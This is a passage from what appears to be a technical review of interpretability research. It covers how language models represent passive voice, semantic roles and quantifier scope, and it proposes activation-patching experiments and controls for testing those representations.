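| Sentence | "was … by" | Passive clause | Author is the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
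| The author was saved by the lawyer. | on | on | on |
| The author was saved. | off | on | on |
| The author saved by the lawyer smiled. | off | on | on |
| The author was very tired by noon. | on | off | off |
| The author was happy by the river. | on | off | off |
| The lawyer was saved by the author. | on | on | off |
| The lawyer saved the author. | off | off | on |

"The author was very tired by noon" is the hardest case for a feature that relies on form, because it has "was", a word ending in "-ed" and "by". Only "very" marks "tired" as an adjective. The first five rows can't separate a voice feature from a role feature, because the two have the same values there. The last two rows separate them by swapping the nouns.

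Where a feature becomes active is also informative. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", "was saved" already shows that the sentence is passive and that the author is the patient, but the agent is unknown until the last noun, because the sentence could have ended "by the river". In "The author saved by the lawyer smiled", the first three words could still continue as an active sentence, so a feature for voice should stay off until "by".

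### Passive features in the first layers

The passive is one of the 99 English phenomena in LinguaLens, and Jing and colleagues place it very early in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 50 varied English sentences through the model, recorded which sparse features were active in each layer, and matched these against the features they had already selected for each phenomenon. Passive voice was among the ten most prominent phenomena in layers 0–2 of the model's 32, along with past tense, plural nouns and linking verbs.

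Such early features may well track form. Three layers of attention are enough to combine "saved" with the "was" just before it, but a reduced relative like "The author saved by the lawyer" is harder to recognise. The ranking also favours features that are active often, and 50 sentences on a broad range of phenomena probably include few passives. A feature that still ranks highly may be responding to something more common, such as "was" or "-ed".

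LinguaLens reports no separate scores for the passive. Its English syntax features average 0.82 on the combined score, but that average also covers phenomena such as clefts and relative clauses. An appendix gives two "passive" features scores of 0.60 and 0.70, but only in a worked example in the instructions for GPT-4o. The paper reports no interventions on the passive features, so it provides no causal evidence about them. It also reports no tests of these features on similar-looking constructions.

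The label "passive" probably fairly describes when the features are active in the LinguaLens sentences. Three linguists agreed with GPT-4o on 279 of 290 sampled features. But if the sentence pairs contrast "is eaten" with "eats", the label would fit a feature for participles, one for passive clauses, and one for subjects that undergo an action.

Other phenomena in the same dataset could separate these three with little extra work. One set covers past participles, which also occur in active sentences such as "The lawyer has saved the author". Another covers middle verbs, as in "The book sells well", where the subject undergoes the action although the clause looks active. A feature for passive voice should be off in both sentences, while a participle feature would be on in the first and a feature for subjects that undergo an action would be on in the second.

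Comparing English with Chinese is another check, because the Chinese passive has no equivalent of "was" or "-ed". A passive feature shared by both languages could not be a detector for those cues. Jing and colleagues found that English and Chinese features overlap less for syntax than for meaning and language use, which makes it less likely that the English passive features are shared.

Researchers can also look for voice in the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons can form circuits as small as those made of SAE features. On subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the MLP's output, in which the neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before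 this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Searching neurons instead of SAE features avoids reconstruction error, feature splitting and feature absorption. But a neuron that seemed to track the passive would need the same checks as an SAE feature. Subject-verb agreement tests can't provide those checks, because the verb agrees with its subject in both active and passive sentences.

### The role-swap experiment

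To compare the influence of form and roles, Denning and colleagues built 94 sets of sentences around actives such as "The lawyer saved the author". Each set crosses voice with roles:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles as the original | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

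The most important comparison is between "The author was saved by the lawyer" and "The author saved the lawyer", since both reuse the original nouns and verb. The nouns are also in the same order, so noun order can't explain any difference between the two sentences.

Denning and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each sentence's vector and that of the original sentence in the bidirectional model BERT and the left-to-right models GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They first rescaled every unit by its usual average and spread so that a few units with very large values would not dominate the result.

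In all four models, the active sentence with reversed roles was closer to the original than the passive was. By contrast, the 117 human participants judged that the passive was closer to the original than the reversed active was, and about as close as the version with synonyms.

This doesn't show that the models lack the roles, because a cosine similarity adds up everything in the vector. Suppose a sentence's vector has three independent parts, which contribute 10 (words), 4 (form) and 2 (roles) to its squared length. Suppose also that reversing the form or the roles flips the sign of that part. The similarities to the original are then:

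- reversed active: (10 + 4 − 2) / 16 = 0.75
- passive: (10 − 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.5

This imaginary model represents the roles perfectly and still produces the pattern that Denning and colleagues found. Their result therefore measures how large the role information is relative to the rest of the vector, and a model may need only a small part of its vector to store who saved whom.

A different method also suggests that a language model's vector at the full stop mostly stores surface word order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recover a sentence from this vector, either as a string of words or as a syntactic parse. An approximation of the vector based on the linear positions of words worked best, even when the network had to produce a parse. They point out that other tokens may hold more syntactic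 information.

### Looking for roles in part of the vector

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues tested whether some subset of the hidden units encodes the roles. A classifier trained on the first set of sentences could succeed without detecting roles, because two of those sentences have the same roles whenever their nouns are in opposite orders and only one contains "by". They therefore wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". These cover 12 structures, each with both assignments of the roles.

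A linear classifier had to decide whether two sentences had the same roles. It was trained on ten of the structures and tested on the other two, for each of the 66 possible held-out pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and accuracy at most layers was below 60%. The best classifier, at layer 5 of GPT-2, had a 95% confidence interval of 59–67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were held out, so it had not learned a general representation of roles.

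The design of the classifier may explain some of this. Suppose a model stores the roles as +1 if the man is the giver and −1 if the woman is. Denning and colleagues subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's, so two sentences with the same roles give 0, and two with opposite roles give +2 or −2, depending on the order of subtraction. A linear classifier has a single threshold, so it cannot put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. It can succeed if pairs with opposite roles always give the same sign, which may have happened in the 99.5% case. Training a probe to identify the agent of a single sentence would avoid the problem.

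The overall similarities also contained a little information about roles. When two sentences differed in only one syntactic property, such as voice, their vectors in the three left-to-right models were more similar if the sentences had the same roles. With two or three differences, the effect disappeared in Llama 2 and Persimmon and reversed in GPT-2.

The attention heads gave much clearer results. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on ten attention weights between the verb and the nouns. The classifier for head 5 in layer 11 reached 79% on held-out structures, and did almost as well on sentence pairs that differed in three properties (78%) as on syntactically similar pairs (80%). In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most structures, whichever noun was the subject.

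This is the study's best evidence for a representation of roles that is independent of voice, but it is correlational. Denning and colleagues did not disable the head or change its attention, so BERT may not use it to interpret the sentence. They studied only BERT's heads because their method needed attention in both directions. A left-to-right model would have to do this differently, because in "The author was saved by the lawyer", the word "saved" can't attend to "lawyer". Instead, "lawyer" would have to attend back to "saved", or a later word would have to attend to both.

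### Editing the subject of a sentence

McCoy and colleagues do intervene, on a task where GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, is asked to turn active sentences into passives. The prompt contains one worked example, followed by a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet", for which the correct output is "The poet was helped by the spy". Many sentences are longer, with adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses around the nouns.

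The intervention relies on tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for vectors to store symbolic structure. Zhang and McCoy's formula, a sum of words bound to positions, has the same form. McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the model's activations and used it to calculate what has to change when "astronaut" replaces "spy" as the subject:

h′ = h + W((f_astronaut − f_spy) ⊗ r)

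Here, too, f stands for a word and r for a position, and W maps the result to the size of the model's activations. The edit applies at every token from "spy" onwards, because later tokens may also carry information about the subject. At each of these tokens, r combines the subject position with that token's position. If the model relies on this structure, it should now write "The poet was helped by the astronaut".

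McCoy and colleagues report that edits of this kind changed the output as expected across the networks and tasks they studied. They also found that the formula worked for combinations of word and role that were missing from the sentences they fitted it to, such as "scientist" as the subject. This suggests that the networks represent "subject" in a similar way for different words.

It is less clear that the edits target a grammatical position. McCoy and colleagues worry that an edit to "the subject noun" may be an edit to "the second word". The concern is serious because linear positions approximated GPT-OSS's activations almost as well as syntactic positions did, particularly in the language tasks.

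Sentences with relative clauses can distinguish an edit that follows grammatical structure from one that follows the order of the nouns. In "The spy who surprised the gardener helped the poet", the second noun is "gardener" but the object of the main clause is "poet". Suppose an edit is meant to replace the object with "astronaut". If it follows the structure, the passive becomes "The astronaut was helped by the spy who surprised the gardener". If it follows the order of the nouns, it replaces "gardener" instead.

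Even an edit that follows the structure would not show that the model represents agents and patients, because the sentences to be converted are all active, with the agent as subject and the patient as object. Asking the model to convert passives into actives would separate agent from subject. If the vector fitted to subjects of active sentences represents the agent, using it to replace "spy" with "astronaut" should also work when the model converts "The poet was helped by the spy", where "spy" comes last and is not the subject.

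### Does a change of voice change a model's answers?

Putting a political statement into the passive should not change how far a model agrees with it. Huang and colleagues tested this with 194 pairs, averaging 30 answers to each statement on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the typical shift between the original and the rewritten statement. It-clefts, such as "It is the certificate that organisers should request", also keep the meaning.

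| Model | Passive | It-cleft | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.74 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

The passive moved the answers less than negation did, as it should. But it still shifted them by over a point in the smallest Gemma model, which is considerable for a change that preserves meaning. The models may be reacting to unusual wording in general rather than failing to understand the passive. Some of the rewritten statements are clumsy, such as "Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events upon entry", and clefts moved the answers even more.

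The patching results don't settle this. Huang and colleagues included passives only for Gemma-3-4B-IT, because no other model's answers changed sides often enough on them. Copying the original statement's activations into the final position of the prompt restored the original answer best in the middle and late layers, and the pattern was broadly the same for the other types of rewrite. The model is probably choosing a number by those layers, so patching them reveals little about how it interpreted the passive.

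### A verb seen only in the active

A model that represents the passive in general should be able to apply it to a new verb. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) taught people and models the invented verb "blorked" using only active sentences, in which certain nouns always appeared as its subject and others as its object. It then tested whether they put these nouns in the right places in "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

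Some training sentences had the form "It is the ___ that the ___ has always blorked", where the object comes first. Learning which nouns come first was therefore not enough. Three experiments varied how easily "blorked" could borrow the meaning of a real verb:

1. White things blork red things, which fits no English verb.
2. Buildings blork vehicles, which fits a few less common verbs such as "shelter".
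3. People blork drinks, which fits many common verbs such as "sip".

In Wilson and Frank's first two experiments, people's accuracy did not reliably differ between active and passive sentences, but all six models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, did worse on passives. In the third experiment, which did not test people, GPT-2, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 2.8B still did worse on passives, BERT was no longer reliably worse, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives than on actives.

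Wilson and Frank conclude that these models extend a verb to the passive by analogy with verbs of similar meaning, while people can also use a purely grammatical rule. If so, researchers could find a passive feature that works for "saved" and "praised" and still miss how the model assigns roles, because part of that knowledge would be specific to individual verbs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though. They learned "blorked" through fine-tuning, which adjusts their parameters to fit active sentences and may have damaged their handling of passives. The human sample also excluded 16 of 56 people in the first experiment and 22 of 62 in the second, including those who had not learned the active pattern. A fairer test would explain the verb in the prompt of a much larger model, without fine-tuning. Researchers could also check whether a voice feature is active at "been blorked"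 when the model puts the nouns in the wrong places. If it is, the model represents the passive but does not use it to assign the roles.

### A patching experiment for roles

None of these experiments changes a model's representation of the roles while keeping the words and the voice the same. Activation patching could do this with four sentences:

- A1: "The lawyer saved the author."
- A2: "The author saved the lawyer."
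- P1: "The author was saved by the lawyer."
- P2: "The lawyer was saved by the author."

Each sentence is followed by "The rescuer was the", and the measure is the logit difference between "author" and "lawyer". The patch goes at the full stop before this prompt. All four sentences end in a full stop, so the different lengths of actives and passives matter less. Because the full stop comes before the prompt, the patch can't simply copy an answer the model has already computed in response to it.

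Suppose P1 receives the patch. Without the patch, the correct answer is "lawyer". The table shows what the model should answer if the patch carries only one kind of information and the model takes the rest from P1.

| Patch comes from | Carries the roles | Carries the noun order | Carries the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | lawyer | author | author |
| A2 | author | lawyer | author |
| P2 | author | author | lawyer |

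For example, a patch from A1 that carries only the noun order makes the model represent the lawyer as the first noun. Since P1 is passive, the first noun should be the patient, so the author becomes the rescuer.

Copying the whole vector would not be enough, because it carries both noun order and voice, which together determine the roles. The researcher would instead need to find a few directions with distributed alignment search, which Yoon and colleagues used to study answers to negated questions, and exchange only those. But those directions might still store noun order and voice separately.

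A different kind of active sentence can rule this out. "It was the author that the lawyer saved" has the same noun order and voice as A2, but the roles are reversed. Patching it from A2 should change the answer from "lawyer" to "author" if the directions carry the roles, and leave it unchanged if they carry only noun order and voice. Patching it from A1 should have the opposite result in each case. The training set for the directions must exclude these sentences, or the search could learn a special rule for them.

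A second question, "The person in danger was the", guards against patches that simply make one noun more likely. If Δ is how far a patch shifts the logit difference towards "author", then

role effect = ½ (Δ for "rescuer" − Δ for "person in danger")

Shifts of +3 and −3 give a role effect of 3, while a patch that shifts both answers by +3 gives 0.

If the patch has no effect, the model may still represent the roles, because it can attend to the nouns instead of the full stop when it processes the question. The next step would be to swap the same kind of directions at the last noun, where even a left-to-right model has processed the whole event. The experiment should include only sentence sets for which the model answers both questions correctly in all four versions. It should also test the directions on nouns and verbs that were not used to find them.

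To test whether these directions are necessary, the researcher would replace the model's values along them with their average over both role assignments. If they are necessary, the model's outputs should no longer distinguish the rescuer from the person rescued, but should still reflect that the sentence involved a lawyer, an author and a rescue. It is worth asking which SAE features make up the directions only after they pass this test. There may be one pair of features for all nouns, such as "agent" and "patient", or a separate feature for every noun in every role.

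## Can the reading of an ambiguous quantifier sentence be located?

Quantifier scope is harder to study than negation or the passive, because no word in "Every farmer owns a donkey" marks the reading. People have to label the reading, and they often disagree. For one of its datasets, *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) kept only sentences on which at least 75% of participants chose the same reading. Even on these sentences, a new group of participants chose the majority reading only about 90% of the time.

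People rely heavily on world knowledge to choose a reading. Kamath and colleagues contrast "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac", where each person presumably had their own burger, with "Every conference attendee attended a networking event", where there was probably just one event. Attali, Scontras and colleagues (2023) found in *Using world knowledge to interpret quantifier-scope ambiguity* that expectations about the world help explain how people interpret sentences such as "Every vote doesn't count". A feature that separates sentences by their preferred reading may therefore be responding only to their subject matter, such as burgers or events, and not to quantifier scope.

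### Entailment and test questions

One reading often entails the other, which limits what a test question can show. This also happens when a quantifier interacts with negation, as in "Every student didn't pass":

- Surface scope: ∀x (student(x) → ¬pass(x)). No student passed.
- Inverse scope: ¬∀x (student(x) → pass(x)). Not all the students passed.

If there are any students, the surface reading entails the inverse one. The table compares this sentence with the two orders of "every" and "a".

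| Sentence | Entailment | Situation that separates the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Every farmer owns a donkey | inverse entails surface | The farmers own different donkeys: only surface is true |
| A farmer owns every donkey | surface entails inverse | The donkeys have different owners: only inverse is true |
| Every student didn't pass | surface entails inverse | Some students passed and others didn't: only inverse is true |

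If a model accepts "Every farmer owns a donkey" in a story about a shared donkey, it may be using the surface reading, which is also true there. The other two sentences are better for testing inverse scope. A model that accepts "Every student didn't pass" after a story in which half the class passed must be using the inverse reading, unless its answer doesn't depend on the story.

Asking about the donkeys directly doesn't reliably show which reading a model has. "Each farmer has a different donkey" fits only the surface reading, but "All the farmers have the same donkey" is compatible with both. A model that has only the surface reading could still choose the second statement because it seems more plausible.

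### The continuation test

Kamath and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). In their first experiment, a model read a sentence and chose between two statements, one for each reading. Many of the sentences came from logic puzzles in law school admission tests. As a control, the model also chose between the statements without seeing the sentence.

| Model | With the sentence | Without it |
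|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 75% |

GPT-4 could often guess the preferred reading from the statements alone, but it did clearly better when it was also given the sentence. Llama 2 7B did worse with the sentence than without it. The results were similar on a larger set of 837 sentences. GPT-4 scored 96% on this set, but it had generated many of the sentences itself.

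GPT-4 got 99% right on the 41 original sentences where people preferred the inverse reading. This doesn't prove that it interpreted them that way, because the inverse reading entails the surface reading. It could interpret "Every conference attendee attended a networking event" as saying only that each person attended at least one, and then choose "the same event" because people at a conference usually attend the same one.

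The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a true/false format taken from an earlier study of ambiguity, GPT-4 scored only 64%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that models may capture the readings but be unreliable when asked to comment on them.

Their second experiment avoids questions altogether by comparing the probabilities of two continuations. After "Bachi usually meets two professors", the continuation "He likes those two professors" (F₁) requires the inverse reading, in which the professors stay the same. "It's a different pair each time" (F₂) requires the surface reading. A control sentence allows only F₁, for instance "There are two professors Bachi usually meets". If S is the ambiguous sentence and C the control, the score is

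α = [log P(F₁ | C) − log P(F₂ | C)] − [log P(F₁ | S) − log P(F₂ | S)]

If F₁ leads F₂ by 4 after the control and by 1 after the ambiguous sentence, α is 3, so the ratio of F₁ to F₂ is about 20 times as high after the control (e³ ≈ 20). On the larger set of 110 items, the average α was positive for every model, ranging from 1.38 for GPT-2 small to 7.05 for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Depending on the model, 76–92% of the individual scores were positive.

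Kamath and colleagues interpret a positive α as sensitivity to the ambiguity, but a model with only the surface reading would also get one. Such a model might favour F₂ by 4 after "Bachi usually meets two professors" and still favour F₁ by 4 after the control. Its score would be 8, higher than a model that allows both readings would get. A second control that allows only F₂, such as "Bachi meets a new pair of professors every week", would fix this. If the model has both readings, its preference after the ambiguous sentence should fall between its preferences after the two controls.

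The scores did correlate with human ratings of the same continuations, at 0.25 to 0.48 on the larger set, so the models are sensitive to something that also affects people's ratings. Part of the correlation may come from simple grammar. GPT-2 did much better on the larger set than on the original 29 items, and Kamath and colleagues suggest this is because more of the new continuations relied on grammatical cues than on world knowledge.

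### English and Chinese

The available readings also depend on the language. Linguists have traditionally held that Mandarin Chinese allows only surface scope in sentences like "Every child climbed a tree", although some experiments suggest that speakers can get the inverse reading too. *Scope Interpretation* (He and Fang) found that people read "a ... every" sentences faster with surface scope than with inverse scope, and that inverse scope was less accessible in Chinese than in English.

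Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, looked for the same pattern in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They wrote 60 sentences in each language, half with "every ... a" and half with "a ... every", and paired each with two stories, one for each reading. They measured the sentence's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, after each story. Lower surprisal means that the model assigned the sentence a higher probability.

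The table gives the average surprisal after the inverse-scope story minus the average after the surface-scope story, calculated from the published averages. A positive difference indicates a preference for surface scope.

| Model | "every ... a", English | "every ... a", Chinese | "a ... every", English | "a ... every", Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERT-large | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
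| DistilGPT2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, English | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2, Chinese | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| LLaMA, English | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| LLaMA, Chinese | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

For "every ... a" in English, all seven models favour surface scope, as people do. For "a ... every", most of the differences favour inverse scope, whereas people prefer surface scope in both languages.

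The surface-scope story for "Every child climbed a tree" and the inverse-scope story for "A child climbed every tree" both have several children climbing different trees. A simpler explanation of both results is that the models may expect either sentence more after a story of that kind, whichever quantifier takes wide scope. The wording of the stories could also contribute. In the published English example for "A child climbed every tree", the inverse-scope story contains "each child climbed", while the surface-scope story is about "a boy".

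Fang and colleagues conclude that inverse scope is less likely in Chinese than in English for the BERT models, as it is for people, but they compare only the inverse-scope surprisals across the two languages. BERT-base's surprisals for the "every ... a" sentences were much higher in Chinese after both stories. Its average for surface scope was 1.6 in English and 3.7 in Chinese. The difference between the stories is a better measure of scope, and for "every ... a" it is smaller or more favourable to inverse scope in Chinese in all seven models, which is the opposite of the human pattern. This is also surprising because the published Chinese example contains the test sentence word for word in the surface story but not in the inverse one, which should favour surface scope.

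DeepSeek-R1, a newer and much larger model, came closer to human judgements. When asked to give probabilities as numbers, it favoured surface scope in 96.7% of Chinese cases and just over 73% of English ones. But the number a model writes may not match the probability it assigns to the sentence.

Fang and colleagues also measured how similar the models' responses were to those of native speakers and language learners. Most groups scored above 0.7, even though the models often had the opposite preference for "a ... every". A high overall similarity can therefore hide the difference that matters most for scope. *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that giving a model the persona of a monolingual or bilingual speaker also influenced its behaviour.

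### Two readings of an unfinished sentence

All this evidence is behavioural. No published study seems to have used sparse autoencoders or activation patching to locate quantifier scope in a language model, and Kamath and colleagues say that they did not investigate where or how models represent it. The closest sparse autoencoder study is about a different kind of ambiguity.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. As with quantifier scope, the same words support two readings. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if "the bill" is the object of "signed", or with "was" if it is the subject of the next clause. Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop if "the song" is the object of "knew", or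 continue with "was" if it is the subject of a new clause.

They looked for SAE features that affected the difference in probability between the two continuations, using the gradient method from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In Pythia-70M, this gave 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences. Most of the early features detected particular words, but some later ones detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

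To test these grammatical features, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at "bill", and also changed the features for the end of the clause. The model then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma, while changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The opposite kind of change made the object reading more likely in the "knew" sentences. So adjusting a few interpretable features can change which reading is more likely, though 2.0 is about five to seven times the average activations that Hanna and Mueller report for features of this type.

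The features are far from a complete explanation. The circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.20 (much too weak) and 3.48 (more than three times too strong), where the ideal is 1.

The study also suggests that the model keeps both readings available. In ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. The two averages add up to more than 100%, so some sentences must have had features of both kinds active at once. The evidence would be stronger if the features for the less likely reading switched off when a sentence allowed only one reading, as in "After the politician rejected the bill".

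Scope is harder to study this way because it doesn't restrict the next word. "Every farmer owns a donkey" can end with a full stop on either reading, and the difference only matters later. Researchers also know less about what to look for. The readings of a garden-path sentence assign different grammatical functions to "the bill", but É. Kiss and Pafel point out that we can't tell by intuition which two structures a scope ambiguity corresponds to. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil also say in *Processing quantification* that scope ambiguity is related to structural ambiguity but not necessarily the same thing.

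Another of Hanna and Mueller's results affects how a scope feature should be tested. They asked Gemma-2-2B questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." It answered 71–83% correctly, depending on the type of sentence. But the features behind these answers barely overlapped with those that predicted the next word (0% and 0.2%), and changing the next-word features had little effect on the answers. Many of the important features promoted "Yes" or "No". A feature that makes "The donkeys" a more likely continuation might therefore have no effect on the answer to "How many donkeys are there?"

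### How a model chooses a plural pronoun

A continuation test for scope depends on whether the model refers back to one donkey or several. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) uses patching to study a simpler version of this choice. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can continue with "them". If "bike" replaces "sister", "them" becomes less likely because people don't usually wave at bikes. The two prompts have the same length, which makes it easy to patch activations between them.

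In Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, only the attention in layer 23 directly affected the probability of the plural pronoun. The two heads with the strongest effects, L23H12 and L23H13, attended from the last word of the prompt to "Mary" and "sister", or only to "Mary" when a singular pronoun was expected. Patching what these heads read at "sister" sharply reduced the probability of "them", but patching the query at the last word had no effect.

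An earlier head, L17H9, passes information to them. It attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but when "with" replaced "and", it attended little to "sister". The model was also less likely to choose a plural pronoun after "with", as people are. Dang and colleagues call L17H9 a "plurality formation head", though the evidence for this label is mostly its attention pattern. Changing "sister" to "bike" also changes whether the second item is alive, so some of the heads found with that pair may respond to that difference instead of plurality. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit may not be specific to reference and that they did not study the MLP layers closely.

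Nothing in this circuit represents scope, because "Mary and her sister" names both people. "Every farmer owns a donkey" has no phrase for several donkeys, so the model has to infer them from "every" and the reading of the sentence. The layer-23 heads could still be the last step of a scope mechanism, if an earlier component sends them information about whether there is more than one donkey.

### A patching experiment for scope

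Adding "The" after the ambiguous sentence turns the contexts about buying separately or jointly into a patching experiment, because the next word can reveal which reading the model prefers:

- Surface context: "The farmers buy separately. Every farmer owns a donkey. The"
- Inverse context: "The farmers buy jointly. Every farmer owns a donkey. The"

The measure is the logit of "donkeys" minus the logit of "donkey". A pronoun would be less useful because "them" could also refer to the farmers. Both forms of the noun should be single tokens, so "donkey" may need to be replaced with a noun such as "car" or "house".

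Dwivedi, Goldhawk and Wood (2010), in *Processing Quantifier Scope*, give similar continuations for "Every kid climbed a tree": "The trees were in the park" and "The tree was in the park". But language models don't always refer back to things as people do. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tested whether models treat something introduced with "a" as available for later reference, which it normally isn't after a negation. All the models passed the basic test by favouring later reference more after an ordinary sentence than after a negated one. Adding "in fact" reversed this preference in every model but did not change people's preference. A scope experiment therefore first has to show that the two contexts change the choice between "donkey" and "donkeys", even when the wording varies.

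Suppose the logit difference is 2 in the surface context and −1 in the inverse context. If copying the residual stream at the full stop after "donkey" from the surface context into the inverse one raises the difference to 1.4, the recovery is 0.8.

The patch could also fail even if the full stop carries the reading, because the final "The" can attend directly to "jointly". To prevent this, the researcher can block attention in every run from all tokens after the ambiguous sentence back to the context. If "separately" still makes "donkeys" more likely than "jointly" does, the information must have passed through the ambiguous sentence.

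Even a recovery of 0.8 would not show that the model represents scope. "Separately" suggests several purchases, so it could activate a feature for plural nouns, like the ones Solinsky and Pakhomov found for verb agreement. If this feature adds 3 to the logit difference when active, it accounts for the full change from −1 to 2 without representing how "every" and "a" relate. A feature meaning "there are several donkeys" would have the same effect.

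A researcher can separate these explanations by measuring how much a candidate feature changes between the two contexts, then adding the same change at the full stop of other sentences. The table gives the expected results for three idealised features. The scope feature represents "every" taking wide scope.

| Sentence and measure | Scope | Plural nouns | Several donkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every farmer owns a donkey": "donkeys" over "donkey" | rises | rises | rises |
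| "The farmer owns a donkey": "donkeys" over "donkey" | no change | rises | rises |
| "Every farmer owns two donkeys", with three farmers: a total of "six" over "two" | rises | no change | rises |
| "A farmer owns every donkey": "farmers" over "farmer" | rises | rises | no change |

"The farmer owns a donkey" is the most important control, because it has no second quantifier for "a donkey" to interact with. If adding the feature still makes "donkeys" more likely, it is a number feature. If it doesn't, the feature might be a scope feature, or the change might be too weak to affect that sentence. "Every farmer owns two donkeys" helps rule out the possibility that the change is too weak. The donkeys are plural on both readings, so a plain number feature has nothing to change, but a scope feature should still affect the total number of donkeys.

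"A farmer owns every donkey" also shows whether the feature represents wide scope for "every" or surface order. In the original sentence, both kinds of feature make several donkeys more likely. In this one, a feature for wide-scope "every" should make several farmers more likely, while a feature for surface order should make a single farmer more likely.

"Every student didn't pass" is a further test that doesn't involve a choice between singular and plural. A general feature for "every" taking wide scope should make the model answer "No" to "Did any student pass?" The unambiguous sentences "No student passed" and "Not every student passed" show how the model answers when the reading is clear. If a feature found with the donkey sentences also produces the "No" answer here, that would be strong evidence for a general representation of scope. If it doesn't, the model may still represent the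 scope of "every" and "a" but handle negation separately.

To check that the feature doesn't just encode the word "separately", the researcher should also test it on new contexts without either adverb, such as "The farmers are rivals" and "The farmers are partners".

### Models that may not choose a reading

The experiment assumes that the model settles on a reading, but it may not need to. AnderBois, Brasoveanu and Henderson note that a sentence like "Every doctor talked to a patient" may not have two readings. Since one reading entails the other, the sentence could have only the weaker meaning, that each doctor talked to at least one patient. Dwivedi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often don't commit to a particular meaning while reading.

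Linguists have formal ways to leave scope open. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses one called Minimal Recursion Semantics to translate sentences into logic. For "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", it lists what each quantifier applies to and limits how the pieces fit together, but doesn't fix the order of the quantifiers. A separate step then produces the possible readings. A language model could do something similar by storing "every farmer", "a donkey" and "owns", and working out how many donkeys there are only when the text requires it.

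Sampling continuations gives some evidence about the reading without examining the model's activations. A model that processes the same text twice under identical conditions produces the same activations, and only the random choice of the next word differs. If it continues "Every farmer owns a donkey" with "The donkey" in 40% of samples and "The donkeys" in 60%, its activations before that choice left both continuations open. A model that tracks number poorly could produce the same split. If the split instead reflects the ambiguity, it should be much less even after unambiguous sentences such as "Every farmer owns a different donkey" and "All the farmers own the same donkey".

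Activations could then show which of three things the model is doing:

- If it commits to a reading, its activations on different ambiguous sentences should fall into two groups along the scope direction, and the group should predict how it continues each sentence.
- If it keeps both readings, features for both should be active on the same sentence, as in the garden-path study. Removing the features for one reading should make the continuation for the other more likely.
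- If it leaves the scope open, patching the scope direction at the ambiguous sentence should have little effect, but patching it at a later question about the number of donkeys should change the answer.

A patch at the ambiguous sentence could also fail because the researcher chose the wrong direction or position. To argue that the model leaves scope open, the researcher would have to show that patching the same direction works at a later position. The researcher could test this by putting the deciding information after the ambiguous sentence, as in "Every farmer owns a donkey. The farmers bought it jointly." The model can only use "jointly" at that word or later. If the activation along the scope direction changes there and controls the answers to later questions about the donkeys, the model can settle the reading after the ambiguous sentence.

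## Can editing the weights confirm what patching finds?

Activation patching changes a single run of a model, whereas a weight edit changes the model's parameters and so affects how it processes every later text. If an edit makes a model ignore "not" in "The cat is not asleep", researchers can test the edited model on arithmetic problems, news articles and passive sentences to measure what else has changed. An ablation applied to every input allows the same measurements, and some weight edits are mathematically equivalent to such an ablation.

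### Three kinds of edit

Removing an attention head is the simplest edit. Leaving out normalisation, Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write the effect of an attention layer on the residual stream r as

r_new = r + Σₕ Wₕoₕ

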